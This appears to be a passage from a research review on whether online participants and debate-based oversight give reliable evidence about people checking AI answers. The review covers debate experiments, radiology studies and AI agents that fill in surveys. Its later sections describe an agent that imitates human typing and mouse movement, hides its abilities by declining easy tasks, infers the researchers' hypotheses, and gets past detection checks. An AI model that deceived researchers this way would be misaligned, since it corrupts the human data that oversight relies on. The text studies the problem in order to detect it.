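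Experienced crowdworkers may also recognise what a study is about. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier work in which Prolific users were more naive than MTurk workers, meaning that fewer of them had become professional questionnaire fillers. The effect of experience on reliance is hard to predict. A worker who has taken part in 20 studies of AI advice may expect planted errors and look for them, or may have learned that copying the AI pays just as well.

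The evidence on attention is contradictory. In *Attentive Turkers*, Hauser and Schwarz (2016) found that MTurk workers did better on attention checks than people from university pools. They had predicted this because MTurk workers learn from taking part in studies. But workers who have learned to spot attention checks may pass them without paying much attention to anything else. Kay (2025) found that neither common attention checks nor recruiting only workers with good reputations solved the problems with MTurk data, and concluded that researchers cannot trust the data. The checks are also less reliable when workers let a chatbot answer for them.

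Kay's warning shouldn't extend to every platform. In the memory experiment by Uittenhove and colleagues, Prolific users produced usable data about twice as often as MTurk workers did. Jones and colleagues excluded 98 of 770 undergraduates (13%) for failing attention checks, looking up answers or responding too fast, but only 15 of 401 Prolific users (4%) under nearly the same rules. Some people may have cheated without admitting it, but on this evidence Prolific users were at least as careful as the students. Which platform researchers use may matter more than whether they recruit crowdworkers or students.

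Crowdworkers can also offer a wider range of ages than students, and they are quicker to recruit. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the undergraduates averaged about 21 years old, with a standard deviation of about 2 years, while the Prolific users averaged 37, with a standard deviation of 14. Researchers can't use a student sample like that to learn whether people in their fifties rely on AI advice more than people in their twenties. Bartneck and colleagues collected their MTurk ratings in a few hours but took several days to find 32 students in the library. Faster recruitment makes it practical to recruit the hundreds of people needed to compare one effect with another.

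Prolific users are therefore a better choice than undergraduates for studying a chatbot that adults of all ages will use, provided that researchers give them an incentive to check its advice.

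## Do results on checking AI answers hold for trained judges and working professionals?

People recruited through Prolific may be poor substitutes for the trained reviewers and professionals who will check an AI system's most important answers. Much of the evidence about trained reviewers comes from experiments on debate, a form of oversight that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for rival answers, and a human judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. Developers would train the systems to win debates, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

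Between 2022 and 2024, four experiments had people judge debates about similar questions. Debate didn't help the crowdworkers and freelancers in the first two, but it did help the more skilled judges in the last two. The later judges also had a different task, so their skill may not explain the difference in results.

### Four experiments with similar questions

All four experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions, mostly about science-fiction stories. Judges chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

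In the first experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had 90 seconds to search a story of about 5,000 words. Some also saw short quotations supporting each answer, and others saw the quotations plus a written argument for each answer. Freelancers wrote the arguments without replying to one another. The quotations raised accuracy from 63–70% to 72–74%, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. With the arguments added, accuracy was 68–72%. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading.

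In a follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) screened judges more carefully, gave them up to five minutes and added a rebuttal on each side. Judges chose the correct answer 72% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals and 75% without them. When the bonuses gave judges more reason to abstain if unsure, the figures were 65% and 67%, and neither difference was significant.

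In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid a story from the judge. Two human debaters could read it and quote short passages, and the judge could question them for as many rounds as the judge thought worthwhile. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies.

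In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models did the arguing. At each turn, the software generated 16 drafts and used the one another model rated most persuasive. It also marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy.

| | Parrish, one turn | Parrish, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
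|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 MTurk workers | 16 Upwork freelancers | 19 university employees, who also debated | 21 workers from the platform Pareto |
| Selection | Scored above 90% on a reading test | Best half of 32 people in a pilot | 12 from the university debate team, 6 researchers and a master's student | Chosen from 30 for agreement with others and clear explanations |
| Practice and feedback | Answer shown after each task | Pilot, then bonus shown after each question | Answer shown after each debate | A week of practice with answers, a week of testing and a calibration game |
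| Pay | $0.15 a task, plus $0.40 if correct | Bonus or penalty of up to $0.60 an answer | Hourly, whatever the score | $35 an hour |
| Access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Comparison | Same material without arguments | Same material without arguments | One expert | One AI model |
| Benefit from debate | None detected | None detected | 10 points | 10 points |

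The judges in all four experiments read text on a website. Michael and colleagues' judges worked for the same university, and the researchers asked debaters to log in at set times each week. But the site hid people's identities until they had finished a debate and given feedback. These experiments therefore can't show whether people check answers better in a supervised room.

Supervision might have mattered, because many of the stories are free online and a judge at home could have found one by searching for a quotation. Reading the story would raise accuracy in both debate and consultancy, so it wouldn't obviously explain the difference between them.

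### Why training can't take all the credit

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped people who already had the story and the relevant quotations. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing experts were more helpful than a single expert who might be lying. Debate could be more helpful than that single expert and still add nothing to a good set of quotations, so the two teams' results don't conflict.

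Khan and colleagues also tested judges who saw only the question and the two possible answers. These judges were right 60% of the time, although they answered a separate set of 24 questions. The gain from 60% to 88% includes the benefit of seeing quotations from the story, which had helped MTurk workers even without arguments. Khan and colleagues didn't show their judges the quotations alone, so we can't tell how much the arguments added.

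The follow-up with Upwork freelancers is the best evidence that careless crowdworkers were not the reason the first experiment found no large benefit. Parrish and colleagues chose 32 people from 144 applicants, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, then kept only the half who did best in a pilot. A large benefit should have appeared with these judges, but with only 16 of them, the experiment could have missed a small one.

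Tests with AI judges also suggest that access to information matters. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges who couldn't see the story. In earlier tests on ten other sets of questions, a GPT-4 judge that had the same information as the debaters did worse with debate on nine of them. People may respond differently, but the difference between these results can't come from how human judges were recruited or trained, because all the judges were AI models.

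The quality of the debaters may matter too. Michael and colleagues also replaced their human experts with GPT-4, which often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. With judges from the same group, debate's advantage went from 10 points with human experts to −2 with GPT-4. But the 95% interval for that 12-point change runs from about −4 to 28, so the change could be due to chance.

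Another weakness of Michael and colleagues' study is that six of its 19 participants belonged to the research team. They knew what the experiment was meant to test and may have tried harder in debates than in consultancies. The team also introduced consultancy four months after it started collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over time. With 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, the true advantage of debate could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points.

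### What training might add

Khan and colleagues gave their judges far more training. In the first week, each judge answered 24 practice questions and saw the correct answers. The site also showed a score meant to reward honest estimates of confidence, but many judges thought they would score best by always claiming to be certain. The researchers removed the score and had the judges spend an hour or two playing a game that teaches people to match their confidence to their accuracy.

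They then ran seven rounds of smaller experiments over five weeks before the main test. Accuracy in debates with a fixed transcript stayed between 86% and 92%. The judges probably did most of their learning about debates in the first two weeks, although the questions and AI models changed between rounds.

The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the preparation helped. The judges worked for more than a thousand hours, which at $35 an hour comes to at least $35,000. Another team could show the fixed transcripts to Prolific users for much less and compare the two groups' results directly.

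Choosing naturally good judges might work as well as training them. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the top half of judges were right in at least 90% of human debates. But the average participant judged only about eight of them. Someone with an 84% chance of being right each time would get all eight right about a quarter of the time, so some of the best judges may have been lucky.

Training could also target specific mistakes. Michael and colleagues blamed 38% of the wrong decisions in human debates partly on judges who missed a clear argument, and 25% on judges who stopped after one round, before either side could expose a lie. Requiring a second round would prevent such early stopping, even with casual judges. Other failures were outside the judges' control. In 67% of the wrong debate decisions that Khan and colleagues examined, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its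 evidence badly.

### Ordinary online participants do better in newer experiments

More recent experiments show that debate can help people who haven't had weeks of training. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Prolific users to judge claims about COVID-19, choosing them from 650 candidates mainly so that half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o used reference sources to argue either both sides or one randomly chosen side, and judges could ask questions.

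Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates and fell from 61% to 60% after consultancies. Participants were especially vulnerable when they had the right answer and a lone adviser argued against it, giving up the right answer in 51% of those sessions. Someone who sees only one confident AI answer at work could be in the same position.

After the sessions, accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy among people with mainstream views, and 5 points higher among sceptics. The difference between the two groups is too uncertain to conclude that the benefit depends on who is judging. Its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 23 points if we treat every session as independent, and the true uncertainty is larger because each person judged several claims.

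*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 Prolific users on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Participants needed only English as a first language and a 95% approval rate on the platform. Each read one exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 was the debater or consultant. They knew much less about the topics than the model did, though the study did not hide a story from them.

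Debate significantly raised accuracy, from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 51% to 49%. The gain from debate is less impressive because the debate group happened to start below 50%, after the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. If everyone in that group had forgotten their first answer and guessed, accuracy would still have risen by about 9 points. The percentages imply that 92 people read these debates, so the final 58% is not significantly better than guessing.

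A second group, of about 127 people, makes the result more convincing. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, well above chance, after they read a debate and before they discussed it with others. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker because the final scores were 58% for debate and 49% for consultancy, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −6 to 24 points.

With these results, every combination of judge and outcome has occurred:

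| | No benefit from debate detected | Benefit from debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Rahman and colleagues; Carro and colleagues |
| Carefully selected or trained judges | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues |

Debate probably doesn't need expert judges to be of some use, but it is much less certain how accurate ordinary judges could become. Carro and colleagues report 58–63% accuracy, far below the 84–88% in the experiments with hidden stories, but their participants had no verified quotations, and many started with false beliefs about the claims they judged. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that oversight researchers have rarely studied such biases. Science-fiction stories avoid the problem because almost nobody has an opinion about them in advance, but a doctor checking an AI diagnosis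 usually already has an opinion about the case.

### Can several casual judges replace a trained one?

Developers could ask several cheap judges to vote instead of training one. If three judges are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent judges are each right 61% of the time, roughly the rate among Carro and colleagues' participants after a debate, their majority vote is right 66% of the time. If each is right 88% of the time, the majority vote is right 96% of the time. Voting therefore helps good judges more than poor ones. Matching a single judge at 88% would take about 27 independent judges at 61%.

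The experiments fit this pattern. In Carro and colleagues' study, groups were right 63% of the time when they voted, and 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Talking to one another didn't help. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgements, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different debate on the question, so pooling may have made up for bad debaters as well as bad judges.

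Judges' confidence is also more useful when the judges are good. When Khan and colleagues kept only the answers that judges were at least 75% sure of, they retained 65% of the answers and accuracy rose to 94%. With a threshold of 85%, Carro and colleagues kept only 28% of answers, and a quarter of those were wrong. A company that sent the other 72% to an expert would save little of the expert's time.

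### When checking is part of the job

Even a well-trained judge in an experiment does a different job from a professional checking AI answers at work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI at work often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, which is more like consultancy than debate. But consultants in these experiments are wrong half the time, and judges know it, so they have much more reason to stay alert than a lawyer whose AI assistant is wrong once in 50 answers.

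Radiologists have studied the difference between testing and ordinary work for longer. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had previously read for patients. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic. They also differed less from one another there, so the laboratory results overstated how much accuracy varied between radiologists.

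This comparison avoids a selection effect because the same people read the same images. The cause of the difference is less clear. No patient's health depended on the laboratory readings, and the laboratory set contained far more cancers than a normal day's work. The comparison may also have favored the clinic, because doctors often discover a cancer only after the original radiologist calls the woman back for more tests.

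Moving a test from a supervised event to the workplace may matter less than moving from a test to real patients. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own clinics and found no significant overall difference in performance. If the readings were independent, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the radiologists weren't randomly assigned, and those at the workshops had slightly more experience (12 years against 10.5). Both groups also knew they were taking a test.

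These studies all compare levels, but a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system needs to know whether its effect on radiologists in a laboratory will hold in the clinic. The evidence on that is mixed. Laboratory studies suggested that an older technology, computer-aided detection, would help radiologists find more cancers by marking suspicious areas. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) found no such benefit in the records of about 324,000 American women. Radiologists detected 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it. Nobody had randomly assigned the software, so differences between clinics could have hidden a small benefit.

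A newer system did better. In *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography* (Rodríguez-Ruiz, Krupinski and colleagues, 2019), 14 radiologists read 240 examinations in a laboratory and detected 86% of the cancers with AI support and 83% without it. MASAI, a Swedish trial, then tested a later version of the software by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method (Hernström and colleagues, 2025).

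The laboratory study correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but it couldn't have predicted the size. In the trial, the software also decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist, so the clinics changed how they divided the work as well as what appeared on the screen. A laboratory study that only adds AI advice to an existing task will miss such changes.

Research on people who check language models has nothing comparable. None of the debate experiments randomly assigned judges to work at home, in a supervised room or as part of their normal job, and Carro and colleagues mention no earlier debate experiment that did. The debate experiments also didn't test professionals on answers from their own work. A lawyer might catch more errors than a Prolific user because of legal training, or fewer because they have many other documents to read.

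## Can researchers still tell that online answers come from people?

Someone recruited through Prolific to judge an AI debate at home can paste both arguments into a chatbot and ask which is right. The researchers would then record a language model's judgement as a person's. The same could happen with a trust rating, a written correction or a choice between two summaries. If a developer trained a reward model on such answers, it would be based on a chatbot's judgements instead of people's. A chatbot can't push a robot arm for a participant, so this problem mainly affects remote studies.

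Participants may use AI for a few answers or leave the whole study to an agent, an AI system that reads and clicks through the pages by itself. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent can complete one survey from a link much more easily than it can keep an account on a recruitment platform for months without being detected.

### What people and software could detect in 2023

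Researchers used to ask for written explanations because neither a simple script nor someone clicking at random could produce a sensible one. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, Christoph Bartneck's group tested whether this safeguard still worked now that chatbots could write explanations. They took the ten longest answers from a study in which people explained whether they would accept a discount on a used car. They had ChatGPT answer the same questions and ran its answers through Undetectable.AI, a service that disguises AI writing.

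Forty-two students read all 20 texts in a laboratory, on computers that could open only the questionnaire. They correctly judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text 76% of the time, recognising 73% of the AI texts and 79% of the human ones. Many looked for spelling and grammar mistakes, but the disguised AI texts contained 13 and the human texts ten. Seven automatic detectors missed every disguised AI text and caught only 10% of the undisguised ChatGPT texts.

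Bartneck's group advised researchers to combine several checks, but thought only the platforms could solve the problem, by finding bad accounts and refusing to pay them. They also warned that checking might eventually make online studies as slow and expensive as in-person ones. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, put the responsibility on researchers instead. Platforms and researchers both need to act, because researchers decide what their own study records but only a platform can follow an account across many studies.

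The 2023 detection rates are no longer a good guide to what researchers can catch. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that text detectors now catch simple AI use easily. But when an agent imitated a respondent with a consistent background and opinions, the detectors' performance fell towards chance.

### How often participants use AI

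In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave people a five-minute survey about drones and privacy and recorded their typing, copying and pasting (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected AI use if someone both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per written question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 Prolific users and 84% of 49 MTurk workers.

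The Prolific figure represents only four people, so the true rate could be from 2% to 19%. The MTurk figure may partly reflect coordinated accounts, because 41% of those workers had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used AI.

Other estimates for Prolific are higher. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 sample in which 34% of people said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific users tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. That figure probably overstates AI use, since people also copy text to look up a word or move their own writing.

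People who use AI to write explanations of their ratings may still rate carelessly. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of other participants, even though every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. The suspected users may have used AI only for the writing and clicked through everything else. A developer who kept only ratings with thoughtful explanations could therefore keep some of the most careless ratings.

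Outside chatbots also cause a problem in experiments that compare people with and without AI help. If people in the unaided group secretly use their own chatbots, the AI's effect will look too small. To prevent this, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) blocked all pasting for participants assigned to write alone and let the others paste only from the study's own AI tool.

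### Agents that complete the whole study

Westwood built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it an invented age, education, income and home state for each survey. The agent remembered its earlier answers and imitated human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. It also hid its abilities by declining 98% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in FORTRAN.

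The agent could also work out what researchers hoped to find. In a replication of an experiment on support for military strikes against democracies and non-democracies, it guessed the purpose in 85% of runs in one condition and 96% in the other. Westwood warns that such an agent can produce data that confirm the hypothesis. An agent that reads about a robot apologising could easily infer that researchers expect it to rate the robot as more trustworthy afterwards.

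Commercial agents were less likely to deceive when Xu and Malkin tested them in February 2026. Google's Gemini agent refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts. When the survey asked people not to use AI, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 attempts. But anyone using an agent to take surveys for money can choose one that refuses less often.

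Such agents are also cheap. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, including three that ran on their own computer for the price of the electricity. Eight of the nine cost $0.60 or less per survey, and the other cost $1.81. Human participants had earned £0.75 for the same survey.

The survey asked people how much they trusted AI. Ratings like this did little to distinguish the agents from 3,242 human participants, but written answers distinguished every agent by a wide margin. Artificial participants are hardest to detect in the kind of rating that many studies of trust in robots and AI rely on.

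Researchers disagree about whether many AI agents already take part in online studies. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform, and the detected responses looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

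The preprint of *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), gives higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If online participants fail by mistake as often as people tested in person, and the tests catch every agent, agents made up about 3.7% of the best platform's sample:

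(6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4) = 3.7%

The real share of agents could be lower, because distracted people at home may fail more often than people in a supervised room. It could also be higher if some agents passed. On this evidence, agents are probably uncommon on the better platforms, but the data were collected when capable agents had only just become easy to use. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

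### What machine answers do to a comparison

If m is the share of machine-made answers, and it is the same with and without the treatment, then:

observed effect = (1 − m) × effect among people + m × effect in machine answers

Suppose an apology raises people's trust by 0.50 points, but 20% of a study's answers come from machines that ignore it. The measured effect will be 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.40 points. If the machines instead guess the hypothesis and raise their ratings by 1.00, the measured effect will be 0.60. If machines gave 84% of the answers, the share Xu and Malkin suspected on MTurk, and ignored the apology, the measured effect would be 0.08.

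The table compares an in-person study with an online study in which 20% of the answers are machine-made.

| Effect in person | Effect among people online | Effect in machine answers | Effect the online study reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | False disagreement |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | False disagreement |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | False agreement |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | False agreement |

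In the last row, the apology has no effect on people online, but the machines' answers produce an effect that happens to match the one in person. Researchers can't correct this by dividing the result by 0.8, because that works only if the apology didn't change the machines' answers.

A shift of 0.10 is small compared with the chance error in most of the robot experiments that used both settings, so contamination on this scale would rarely be their biggest problem. But in a study with thousands of online participants, the same shift could look like a clear difference between settings, and recruiting more people from the same source wouldn't remove it.

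Machine answers can also create a false effect if they are more common in one treatment group than in the other. Suppose people rate their trust in the robot at 5 and machines give it a 6, whether or not the robot apologises. Suppose also that the apology version takes longer to read, and 20% of its participants use agents, compared with 10% in the other version. The average ratings will be 5.2 and 5.1, so the apology will seem to have raised trust by 0.1.

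Participants who use AI to answer may also shift average ratings. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users said they were more comfortable than other participants with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict rules on data. These differences could come from the models' output or from careless clicking. A researcher who overlooked them might conclude that people are more relaxed about machines when surveyed online than in person.

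### Which checks help

Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, compared several checks in *Authenticity checks* (2026), using 125 people and 125 survey attempts by five agents.

| Check | Agent attempts caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that need consistent answers | 30% | 15% |
| Altered visual illusions and a moving-robot task | 100% | 29% |
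| reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor seems | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |
| Prolific's own bot check | 100% | 0% |

The perfect score for Prolific's product is limited evidence, because the 125 attempts came from only five agents, one of which Prolific had built. When agents are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most of the participants flagged are people. If ten of 1,000 participants were agents, tracking mouse movements would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 40 people.

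Rilla and colleagues' results imply that three checks together would have caught all nine of their agents on every attempt, although no single check caught all nine. An instruction hidden from human readers caught five, a log of paste attempts caught two, and reCAPTCHA caught the other two. However, nobody had adapted these agents to avoid the checks. *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research* (2025) already lists reCAPTCHA and hidden questions among the techniques that no longer work.

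Keystroke records have similar limits. Claude's agent filled in Xu and Malkin's text boxes without producing any normal keyboard signals, which made it detectable, but Westwood's agent types letter by letter and corrects its mistakes. Blocking paste can also backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they still suspected AI use in at least 27.5% of responses, and 29% were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data. On Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none when Xu and Malkin asked participants not to use AI, but the groups were too small to show that the request worked.

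CloudResearch checks each participant's selfie against a government identity document before they can take surveys on its Connect platform. This makes it hard to open hundreds of false accounts, but a real person can still pass the check and then have an AI agent answer the survey.

Video tests are easy for people, but they have the same weakness, because a participant could solve the puzzle and then let the agent continue. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 managers on Prolific correctly read a number hidden in a moving image, in about 11 seconds on average. Westwood's agent views a video as still images taken three seconds apart, so it might miss a number that appears only through movement.

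Researchers can supervise participants for the whole session. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, or the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams. Researchers could also randomly assign some remote participants to a supervised video call and compare the treatment effects with and without supervision, though being watched might change how people rate a robot.

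In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method, in which researchers recruit widely for a first study and then invite back only the people who gave good data. This should remove many machine-generated answers, but people who pass every check may also be unusually careful with AI advice, so a study of over-reliance that included only them could underestimate the problem.

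### Bad answers are older than chatbots

Inattentive and dishonest participants were a problem long before language models. Bartneck's group describes a 2020 study in which researchers classified 94.5% of 271 online responses as fraudulent. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman found many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues found that differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI-assisted answers.

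Participants can cheat in laboratories too. A student with a phone can ask a chatbot for help unless someone is watching, and one participant in the 2023 detection experiment signed up twice and denied it. But a researcher in the room can take the phone away and see that a person is there.

Remote studies are safest from AI agents when people have to act instead of just giving a rating. In Gordon's test, people made an average of 85 mouse movements per page, while most agents made between six and ten. A study in which people steer through a burning building or press a key when a robot makes a mistake already records this kind of behaviour. An agent could learn to imitate it, but would have to react at the right moments as well as give plausible answers. Choosing the better of two summaries takes only one click, so preference data for chatbots are much easier to fake.

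Most older comparisons of online and in-person results don't have this problem because researchers collected the data before capable AI agents existed. The laboratory and online samples in Many Labs, for example, date from 2014 or earlier. Their agreement is evidence that people behaved alike in the two settings, but not that an online sample collected today would match a laboratory one. AI-generated answers also can't be the reason Mechanical Turk workers abandoned a guide robot that people in a real building followed.

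The newer comparisons are harder to interpret. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated responses in those conducted after 2022 than in the earlier ones. Even careful screening misses someone who asks a chatbot what to think and then types the answer in their own words. In 2015, MTurk workers agreed with one another about LEGO faces more than students did, probably for reasons that had nothing to do with chatbots. If a study found the same result now, several of the workers might have asked the same chatbot.
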